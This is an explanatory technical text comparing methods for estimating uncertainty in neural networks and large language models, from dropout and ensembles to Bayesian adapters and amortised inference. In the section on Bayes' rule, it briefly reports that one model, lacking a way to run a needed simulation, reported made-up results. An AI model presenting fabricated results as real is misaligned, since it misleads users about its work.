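The thesis proposes a distribution that varies the weights only in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged to first order. On large models, it reports better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than established methods. Those weight directions, which the training data leave unconstrained, also caused the dead-pixel failure on corrupted images, so accuracy on such images would be an important further test.

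### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, and users normally turn it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network repeatedly with different units switched off, and using the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They showed that training with dropout approximately minimises a KL divergence to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, so the procedure is a form of variational inference.

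A network already trained with dropout needs no further training. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), the number of parameters and the training procedure stay the same. Prediction takes T forward passes, which can run in parallel.

The weakness of dropout is that the spread of its predictions depends heavily on choices unrelated to the evidence. Suppose a network outputs 10 as the sum of equal contributions from its last units, with a dropout rate of 10%. The standard deviation is 1.05 with 10 units and 0.33 with 100, whether the network saw a hundred examples or a million. Training can change the contributions, but nothing forces the spread to shrink as data accumulates at the rate Bayes' rule requires. Gal and Ghahramani found that both a ReLU and a tanh network became more uncertain beyond the end of their atmospheric carbon dioxide data, but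 they had to draw the tanh network's bands at eight standard deviations instead of two to make them visible.

### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

A deep ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and M times the storage. Different random starts usually lead to different modes, so disagreement among the members reflects differences between modes. But each member is a single point, and *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes the ensemble as approximating the posterior with zero-width spikes at local peaks.

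Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian inference. Wilson and Izmailov regard an ensemble as a rough approximation to the posterior average. Wild and others concluded in 2024 that an ensemble isn't Bayesian unless its networks are trained jointly, with a term that pushes them apart. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* argues that ensembles are exactly Bayesian if the prior is learned from the data. The prior that makes the data most probable puts all its probability on the best-fitting networks. Since these networks all fit equally well, applying Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. This holds for any set of best-fitting networks, including the members of an ensemble.

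The proof is valid if training finds the best fit, but the same argument would make a single trained network Bayesian, with a prior that was certain of its weights. Calling a method Bayesian therefore doesn't guarantee that its uncertainty is the right size, and the coverage guarantee for Bayesian intervals doesn't apply to a prior chosen after seeing the data. The same paper cites work by Abe and others, who found that a single larger network with an ensemble's accuracy also matched its uncertainty estimates. Some of the benefit of ensembles may come from better accuracy rather than diversity.

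### A posterior with two modes

An example with two inputs shows what each method omits. The posterior has two equally probable modes. For input A, networks in one mode predict values around 10 and networks in the other predict values around 14. For input B, networks in both modes predict values around 10. The standard deviation within each mode is 0.5 for both inputs. The total variance is the average variance within the modes plus the variance of their means. For input A this is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, which gives a standard deviation of 2.06.

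*Calibration of Deep Probabilistic Models with Decoupled Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) explains that a variational Gaussian tends to cover only one mode of such a posterior. If we treat the prediction for A as the only uncertain parameter, the KL divergence is 0.69 for a Gaussian fitted to one mode and 1.87 for the best Gaussian that covers both. If each mode had a standard deviation of 1, a wide Gaussian would have the lower divergence. The table shows the standard deviation from each method, excluding observation noise.

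| Method | Training, in networks | Passes per prediction | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | – | – | 2.06 | 0.50 |
| Variational inference, one mode | More than 1 | S | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Laplace | Slightly more than 1 | S | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dropout, 10 equal units | 1 | S | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Dropout, 100 equal units | 1 | S | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Deep ensemble, large M | M | M | 2.00 | 0 |
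| M variational or Laplace fits, large M | More than M | S | 2.06 | 0.50 |

The dropout rows are for a network in the mode around 10. The deep ensemble's uncertainty is nearly right for A, where the modes disagree, but zero for B. A small ensemble is less reliable because five networks all land in the same mode 6% of the time. Combining several local fits recovers both parts of the uncertainty, but only because the two modes are equally probable and equally easy to reach.

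### Why do comparisons with MCMC disagree?

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that variational inference gave better uncertainty than MCMC in most of their tests. They fitted a wavy curve with one input and 500 noisy observations, using mean-field variational inference and HMC with the No-U-Turn Sampler. With one hidden layer, HMC had the lower average error at every width, but its 95% intervals for the curve were too narrow. Beyond the range of the training data, the coverage of HMC's intervals in wide networks was close to zero. Variational inference ignored the data in networks with 1,000 or more sigmoid units, as theory predicts, but not in ReLU networks.

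They also combined ten variational fits from different random starts. Weighting the fits equally worked about as well as stacking, which chooses the weights to maximise an estimate of accuracy on unseen points. Both improved the uncertainty estimates and brought the accuracy close to HMC's. For a network of 20 units, one HMC run took as long as 35 variational fits, so ten fits took less than a third of the time.

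Kobialka and colleagues report the opposite ranking. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 76,106 weights, sampling did best:

| Method | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 78.5% | −1.673 | 12.9 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 71.3% | −0.841 | 15.8 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 82.2% | −0.534 | 11.6 |
| Sampling, 10 warm-started chains | 82.7% | −0.515 | 14.4 |

The times come partly from different software, so they are a poor guide to how much computation each method needs. Sampling also had the best log-likelihood on four tabular datasets. Klein likewise found that, on a two-dimensional problem, NUTS usually detected unfamiliar inputs better than variational inference, which could match it only with careful tuning.

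The two main studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Sheinkman and Wade | Kobialka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One synthetic curve | Four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 |
| Networks | One layer of 20 to 2,000 units, or up to six layers of 20 | Three layers of 16 units, or a small ResNet |
| Starting points | Random | Trained networks |
| Warm-up per chain | 1,000 NUTS iterations | 50,000 steps (tabular), 5,000 (CIFAR-10) |
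| Sampling per chain | 1,000 to 4,000 iterations | 10,000 steps (tabular), 25,000 (CIFAR-10) |
| Measures | Average error, interval coverage | Average error or accuracy, log-likelihood |

The chain lengths are not directly comparable, because one NUTS iteration can require hundreds of gradient evaluations. The starting points probably matter more. For the tabular data, Kobialka and colleagues used Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues' MILE sampler, whose warm starts avoid the implausible regions where chains with random starts often get stuck.

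Sheinkman and Wade suggest poor mixing as a reason for HMC's narrow intervals. But when they pooled ten HMC runs of the 20-unit ReLU network, coverage hardly improved. If the runs had been stuck in modes with different predictions, pooling them should have widened the intervals, so missed modes are not a convincing explanation for that network's narrow intervals.

The prior on the noise may also have contributed to the poor coverage. It is a half bell curve with a scale of 0.001, while the noise in the data had a scale of 0.25. If both are standard deviations, as the priors on the weights suggest, a rough calculation puts the most probable noise level at about 0.07. Even an exact posterior would then give the observations too much weight and produce intervals that are too narrow. Variational inference used the same prior, but it tends to overstate the variance near the training data, and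 this second error may have offset the first and given it better coverage. This wouldn't explain its advantage beyond the range of the data.

Different measures also favour different methods. Sheinkman and Wade left out log-likelihood because a higher value doesn't guarantee a more accurate posterior. Coverage doesn't penalise intervals for being too wide.

The low variational log-likelihoods in Kobialka and colleagues' tabular results probably reflect an oversized noise level more than a bad approximation of the posterior. Given the average errors they report, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.02 for every prediction would reproduce all four log-likelihoods to within 0.003. If the targets were standardised, as the size of the errors suggests, that is about the standard deviation of the targets across the whole dataset. The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem, because a classifier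 has no separate noise level.

The studies also test different alternatives. Kobialka and colleagues compare ten chains with what is apparently a single variational fit, rather than the ensemble of fits that Sheinkman and Wade recommend. In the CIFAR-10 table, moving from variational inference to a deep ensemble gained 0.31 nats per image, and moving from there to sampling gained only another 0.02. For image classification on familiar data, a deep ensemble therefore comes close to sampling.

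The gap can be much larger in small regression problems. On the airfoil data, Kobialka and colleagues gave sampling and an ensemble the same computing time, which was enough to run ten chains or train 125 networks. Sampling had a log-likelihood of 0.77, compared with 0.03 for the ensemble, and half the average error. If each chain stored 1,000 networks, as in their other tests, a prediction took 10,000 forward passes with sampling and 125 with the ensemble.

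### Uncertainty from a single pass

Single-pass methods avoid running the whole network many times. Some measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Others attach several output layers, or heads, to one shared network. The shared part runs once, and the heads add little computation.

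Because heads trained on the same features learn nearly the same function, *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on correlations between the heads' internal activations. The paper compares this penalty with an older one that makes the heads' weights point in different directions, and with a deep ensemble of ten networks. Training used five CIFAR-10 classes, and the unfamiliar images came from the other five or from photographs of house numbers. The last two columns show AUROC.

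| Method | Variance between members (×10⁻³) | ECE | Other classes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 62.3% | 72.3% |
| 10 heads, weight penalty | 0.05 | 0.135 | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| 10 heads, activation penalty | 9.3 | 0.090 | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 22.1 | 0.035 | 66.6% | 67.2% |

The activation penalty closed about a third of the calibration gap between a single network and the deep ensemble, while using roughly as much compute for prediction as one network. Variance between members was about 170 times as high as with the weight penalty, but detection of unfamiliar images got worse. The penalty favours disagreement between members whether or not the data justify it, so the variance isn't a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty.

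Results were better with a stronger network, a ResNet-18 with 94% accuracy. With 32 heads, the ECE was 0.008 using the activation penalty and 0.044 using the weight penalty. But the extra heads were not worth adding just to detect unfamiliar images. With the activation penalty, their AUROC was 85.8% for unfamiliar images similar to the training data and 91.2% for very different ones. This was about the same as using the single network's ordinary confidence (85.9% and 90.9%) and worse than a method based on distance to the nearest training examples (88.7% and 93.4%).

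### Calibration and coverage without a posterior

Temperature scaling, described earlier, is the simplest fix for overconfidence. If the raw scores of two classes differ by 4, dividing both by 2 lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. Fitting the divisor on held-out data takes very little computation.

This is enough when new inputs resemble the held-out data and a user mainly needs a threshold such as 95% to be right on average. It adds no information about epistemic uncertainty.

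Conformal prediction, which the lung cancer system described earlier uses to limit errors, returns a set of possible answers. To get coverage of at least 1 − α:

1. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training, and give each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to its true label.
2. Find the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), counting from the smallest and rounding the rank up.
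3. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than that.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the new example is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cutoff, however bad the model is.

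The guarantee is an average over inputs. If 80% of patients are easy cases with 98% coverage and 20% are hard cases with 58%, the overall coverage is 90%, but a doctor treating a hard case can't rely on that figure. The guarantee also fails if the new inputs come from a different population, as it did in the lung cancer study when the data included patients with other cancers.

Conformal prediction is enough when someone needs to limit the error rate over a stable stream of cases and has labelled examples from that stream. It doesn't show which inputs are unfamiliar or where more data would help, so those tasks still need an epistemic signal from an ensemble, a posterior or a measure of distance. Conformal scores can also be computed from a BNN's posterior predictive. The coverage guarantee then holds even if the chains mixed badly, and a more accurate posterior would give smaller prediction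 sets.

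## Can large language models be given posterior uncertainty at a bearable cost?

Large language models often give wrong answers to questions they could have declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, measures wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it answers partially or not at all. The lowest share was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. In November 2026 the same firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate can differ a lot between models from one developer. In September, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its GPT-6 Astra.

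These figures measure abstention, not posterior uncertainty. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and scored 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

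Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than declining when the probability of being right is above 0.5, which is the earlier referral rule with a different threshold. Many other tests don't penalise wrong answers, so a guess can only help. Training a model to decline more often reduces guessing, but doesn't by itself make the model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A posterior might do that, if sampling it took a practical amount of compute.

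### Why the full posterior is out of reach

Model weights are commonly stored in two bytes each, so S sampled copies of a model with N billion weights take up 2NS gigabytes. One hundred copies take up 1.6 terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights and 200 terabytes for a model with one trillion.

Language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a forward pass. With S networks, each token takes S passes, so a 500-token answer from 100 networks takes 50,000 passes instead of 500.

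Drawing the samples would take even more computation. Developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times, so computing one gradient over all the text takes a large fraction of the arithmetic used in the original training run. The HMC experiment on CIFAR-10 used about 70,000 full-data gradients for a single proposal. Minibatches avoid full-data gradients, but they don't reduce the storage or the number of forward passes.

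Even Sommer and Rügamer write that sampling has so far mostly involved networks with millions of weights, and that only crude approximations are feasible with billions. They recommend working on problems of intermediate size, including the small sets of weights that developers add to a language model to adapt it to a new task.

### Making only the adapters Bayesian

The standard way to add such weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a trained weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it:

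W + (α/r) × BA

Here α is a fixed scale, B has r columns and A has r rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, the correction has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W.

A Bayesian adapter has a posterior over A and B only, and all the samples share W. At two bytes per weight, 100 samples of an adapter with 4.5 million weights take up 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 1.4 terabytes for 100 copies of a model with 7 billion weights. The adapter saves less computation than storage, because an adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so most of the network has to run again for each sample.

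As with other partially Bayesian networks, the uncertainty covers only the sampled weights. An adapter's posterior represents the uncertainty that remains after training on the new task's data, but not whether the original training text was enough to establish a particular fact, so it does not directly remedy the guessing that AA-Omniscience measures.

Sampling an adapter with MCMC is also difficult because doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves BA unchanged. The likelihood therefore has curved ridges like those described earlier.

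Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, avoid MCMC and use variational inference. In their method, a 9-by-9 matrix U controls each adapter matrix. For A,

A = T₁UT₂ + noise

where T₁ and T₂ are learned matrices that expand U to the size of A. The method learns a distribution over U, starting from an independent bell curve for each entry and reshaping the result with a small invertible network. This allows for distributions that are skewed or correlated. If the distribution shrinks to a point and the noise vanishes, what remains is an ordinary LoRA adapter.

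Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on six sets of questions. The table shows the ECE of four methods.

| Question set | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| WinoGrande-M | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.092 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
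| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

Bayesian-LoRA improved greatly on ordinary LoRA, but so did the alternatives. The Laplace approximation, fitted after training, had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA on four of the six datasets, and temperature scaling had a lower ECE on two.

The 84% reduction in ECE on WinoGrande-S also looks weaker when judged by NLL. Bayesian-LoRA reduced the NLL from 2.75 to 0.79, but temperature scaling reached 0.68. WinoGrande questions have two options, so a model that gave each a probability of 50% would have an NLL of 0.69.

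Some of the improvement may come from label smoothing, which Lin and colleagues used with Bayesian-LoRA. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence by training a model towards probabilities slightly below 1. The ordinary adapter's NLL on WinoGrande-S implies an average penalty of roughly 8 nats for each wrong answer. A penalty that large is hard to reconcile with label smoothing and suggests that the two methods were not trained in quite the same way.

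The evidence is better for unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 0.165 on law questions, compared with 0.352 for ordinary LoRA, 0.227 for temperature scaling and 0.239 for Laplace. It also had the lowest ECE on computer science and health. On engineering, its ECE was 0.204, higher than temperature scaling (0.161) and Laplace (0.128). Even on law, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points.

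The method also improved calibration in larger models that wrote out solutions to mathematics problems. It reduced the ECE over the solutions from 0.122 to 0.058 for a model with 14 billion weights, compared with 0.071 for Laplace, and from 0.090 to 0.063 for a model with 30 billion weights. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

The next table gives the computation relative to ordinary LoRA on WinoGrande-M.

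| Method | Training time | Peak memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-LoRA, 2 samples | 1.23 | 1.003 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.23 | 1.003 | 2.8 |
| Laplace over the adapter | 1.12 | 1.004 | 4.4 |
| Laplace over the last layer | 1.05 | 1.002 | 1.9 |
| Ensemble of 3 adapters | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Training takes little compute by the standards of this field, and most of the extra compute goes to predictions. A user who doesn't need an uncertainty estimate for a question can avoid this by merging the average adapter into the fixed weights, and get an answer as quickly as from the ordinary model. But the posterior is variational, so it may miss other modes just as mean-field inference does.

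### Sampling the last layer of Llama 3

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) also tried stochastic-gradient MCMC on a language model, though not on adapters. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, they sampled all 218 million weights of the last attention layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and held the rest fixed. They ran ten SGHMC chains in parallel for 20 passes through a set of science textbooks and saved the final network from each chain.

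The test used 100 factual statements about science with the last word removed. The models had to predict that word, first in English and then in Samoan translation, and the goal was to tell the two languages apart using the models' uncertainty.

| | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | One SGHMC chain | Ten SGHMC chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, total uncertainty | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
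| AUROC, epistemic uncertainty | – | – | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| NLL, English | 4.68 | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.40 |
| NLL, Samoan | 11.41 | 9.87 | 9.98 | 9.83 |

The ten chains raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95. Two-thirds of that gain came from the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the rest came from separating out the epistemic part. But predictions of the English words were slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

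The single chain's epistemic uncertainty did far worse than chance. Its networks disagreed more about English than about Samoan, so a system relying on this signal would have treated the unfamiliar language as the familiar one. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed in one mode and collected nearly identical networks. That would explain why its networks disagreed so little, but not why they disagreed less about Samoan than about English. The result is a reason not to save compute by running fewer chains.

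Ten copies of the sampled layer have 2.2 billion weights in total, about a quarter as many as the full model. All ten networks share the layers below it, so those layers need to run only once per token. Training took about 16 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. These computing requirements are manageable, but the test was easy, since ordinary software can distinguish Samoan from English. Distinguishing a true statement from a plausible false one in the same language would be much harder.

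The experiment doesn't include a plain ensemble of ten fine-tuned layers, so it is unclear how much the sampling itself contributed. It may have contributed little, because the noise SGHMC adds to ordinary training becomes very small when there is a lot of data, as Duffield and colleagues point out. But removing the noise did make predictions worse for a much smaller network on film reviews.

### What is a language model uncertain about?

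A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and normally one of them is right, so disagreement among plausible networks is disagreement about the answer. In open-ended text, many wordings are right, but the standard formulas count each wording as a different answer.

When asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Canberra" with a probability of 0.4, "It's Canberra" with 0.3 and "The capital is Canberra" with 0.3. The entropy is 1.09 nats. It would be the same if the model wrote "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" with those probabilities, although only the second case shows uncertainty about which city is the capital.

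Duffield and colleagues class the choice among synonyms as aleatoric uncertainty, so separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty should remove it from the epistemic part. This works if all the sampled networks give each wording the same probability. If half of them begin the answer with "It's" 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time, the mutual information for that first word is 0.37 nats, even if every network goes on to write "Canberra". This quantity is well defined and would shrink with more data, but it isn't what a user wants to know, which is why researchers dispute what epistemic uncertainty should mean for text.

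Averaging the networks is also less simple, because the posterior predictive for a passage averages the probabilities that the networks give the whole passage, not each word separately. Suppose two networks are equally plausible, and one begins its answer with "Yes" 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. After a "Yes", the correct average gives the first network a weight of 0.9 for the next word. Keeping both weights at 0.5 gives the second network equal influence over the justification for an answer it would rarely have given.

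### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and others introduced in 2023, deals with synonyms by measuring uncertainty over meanings:

1. Sample several complete answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another language model.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If seven of ten answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. If all ten mean Canberra, it is zero, even if their wording varies. The method works on an existing model without further training, but it requires generating ten answers and comparing them.

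Semantic entropy uses answers from only one setting of the weights, so it can't show what other plausible networks would answer. If a model has firmly learned a falsehood, it may repeat it in all ten sampled answers, giving a semantic entropy of zero. One could instead sample several answers from each of several networks and compute the mutual information between the choice of network and the meaning of the answer. With ten networks and ten answers from each, every question would require generating 100 complete answers.

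### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state a probability takes even less compute, since the reply adds only a few tokens. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that it has the properties of a probability.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts the stated probabilities as fair prices. For example, if a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the implied fair price for a pair of bets on them is 1.10, but the pair always returns 1.

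When each question came in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and probability rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When the related questions came in the same chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The separate-chat result is more relevant to a referral system, which would normally ask about each case in its own chat.

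Coherence is also a weaker property than calibration. A forecaster who gives every event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening is coherent, but those events may happen only half the time. Users therefore have to check stated confidence against outcomes, and can recalibrate it like any other score.

### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models can calculate a posterior from evidence in the prompt. In their ProteinWorld task, a sample belongs to one of eight invented protein classes. The prompt contains the prior probability of each class, the distributions that link classes to experimental results, and the results so far. The model then gives a probability for each class, and the researchers compare these probabilities with the exact posterior.

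Models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning gave probabilities that were far from the exact ones after only a few experiments. They also had to choose which experiment to run next, and by the end, the average probability they gave to the correct class was more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent.

With reasoning switched on, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic. The models often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct result, so this accuracy requires extra computation.

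A harder version had no closed-form solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed a simulation, but when it had no way to run one, it reported made-up results. When it could execute code, it wrote a working Monte Carlo program and matched the Bayesian agent.

In another test, the models played Twenty Questions, guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. This game has no external posterior, so Filbry and colleagues checked whether each model's probabilities followed from its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

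The ProteinWorld results show that a language model with suitable tools can apply Bayes' rule to a short list of hypotheses when someone has specified the prior and the likelihood. They don't show that its confidence in a remembered fact reflects the evidence in its training text. Calculating that confidence would require hypotheses and evidence that aren't in the prompt.

### Paying for inference once

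MCMC starts afresh for every new dataset. Amortised inference trains one network to give posterior answers directly, so that most of the computation happens once, during training. A simple version has three steps:

1. Draw a theory from the prior and use it to simulate some data and the answer to a question.
2. Train a network to predict the answer from the data and the question, with NLL as the loss.
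3. Give the trained network real data and read off its answer.

This works because only the true conditional probabilities minimise the expected NLL. In the earlier bag of coins, half the coins land heads 80% of the time and half 20%. Each simulation draws a coin and flips it twice, and the network predicts the second flip from the first. When the first flip is heads, the second is also heads in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of these simulations. A well-trained network will therefore output 0.68, the exact posterior predictive probability, without computing a posterior over coins.

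Suppose training such a network takes 10 million units of computation and each answer takes 1 unit, while an MCMC run takes 1,000 units per question. After about 10,000 questions, the network will have used less computation in total than MCMC.

Amortised inference is central to Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. One network would generate theories about what caused the observed data, and a second would answer questions by approximating an average over those theories. The posterior is over causal theories, not network weights. The prior favours short theories by halving a theory's probability for each additional bit of description.

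One argument against using MCMC for this job is that it can be very slow and inaccurate because it has difficulty moving between modes. A generator avoids this difficulty because it builds each theory from scratch. It may also learn patterns common to the good theories found so far and use them to propose good theories that it did not encounter in training.

A generator can learn the posterior without knowing p(D). Let q(t) be the probability that it produces theory t. In simplified form, one suitable loss is

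[ln Z + ln q(t) − ln(p(D | t) p(t))]²

where Z is a number learned along with q. If the loss is zero for every theory, then q is the exact posterior and Z equals p(D). Bengio and colleagues stress that this kind of training has only one perfect solution and that the network can generate its own training examples. More computation should therefore keep improving the approximation, even without new data.

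### Errors that are hard to see

The main objection is that an amortised network can be wrong without visible sign. Suppose there are only two theories, and their prior times likelihood is 6 and 4 in some unit, so their posterior probabilities are 60% and 40%. If training only visits the first theory, the generator can set q to 1 for that theory and Z to 6. The loss is then zero on every example seen in training, even though the generator gives a probability of 100% to a theory that should have 60%.

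Bengio and colleagues accept that no practical search can guarantee finding every mode, and they compare training to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Amortised inference moves the search for modes from query time to training time, but the search still has to succeed. It is reasonable to hope that a generator will generalise to unvisited modes when good theories resemble one another, but less so when the right theory is unlike any known one.

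They propose two partial remedies. One is to include among the candidates every theory that human scientists have already put forward. The other is to estimate the network's error and allow for it, for example by requiring a lower estimated probability of harm before permitting an action. The second remedy suits small errors around modes the network has found, but an error estimate based on the theories it has visited can't account for a theory it has missed.

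With MCMC, disagreement between chains can show that some have missed a mode. The closest equivalent for amortised networks is to train several separately and compare them, but this multiplies the compute needed for training and can't detect a theory that all of them miss.

Another check is to draw theories from the prior, simulate data from each, and see whether claims to which the network assigns 80% probability are true 80% of the time. But this check averages over the prior. A theory with a prior probability of one in a thousand would appear in about ten of 10,000 simulations, so the network could be badly wrong about it and still look well calibrated. The cautious guardrail described earlier depends on such improbable theories.

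Nobody has yet tested the approach at the scale of a leading language model. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have used these methods to sample causal theories only in narrow domains, where the theories are short enough for a comparatively small network to generate.
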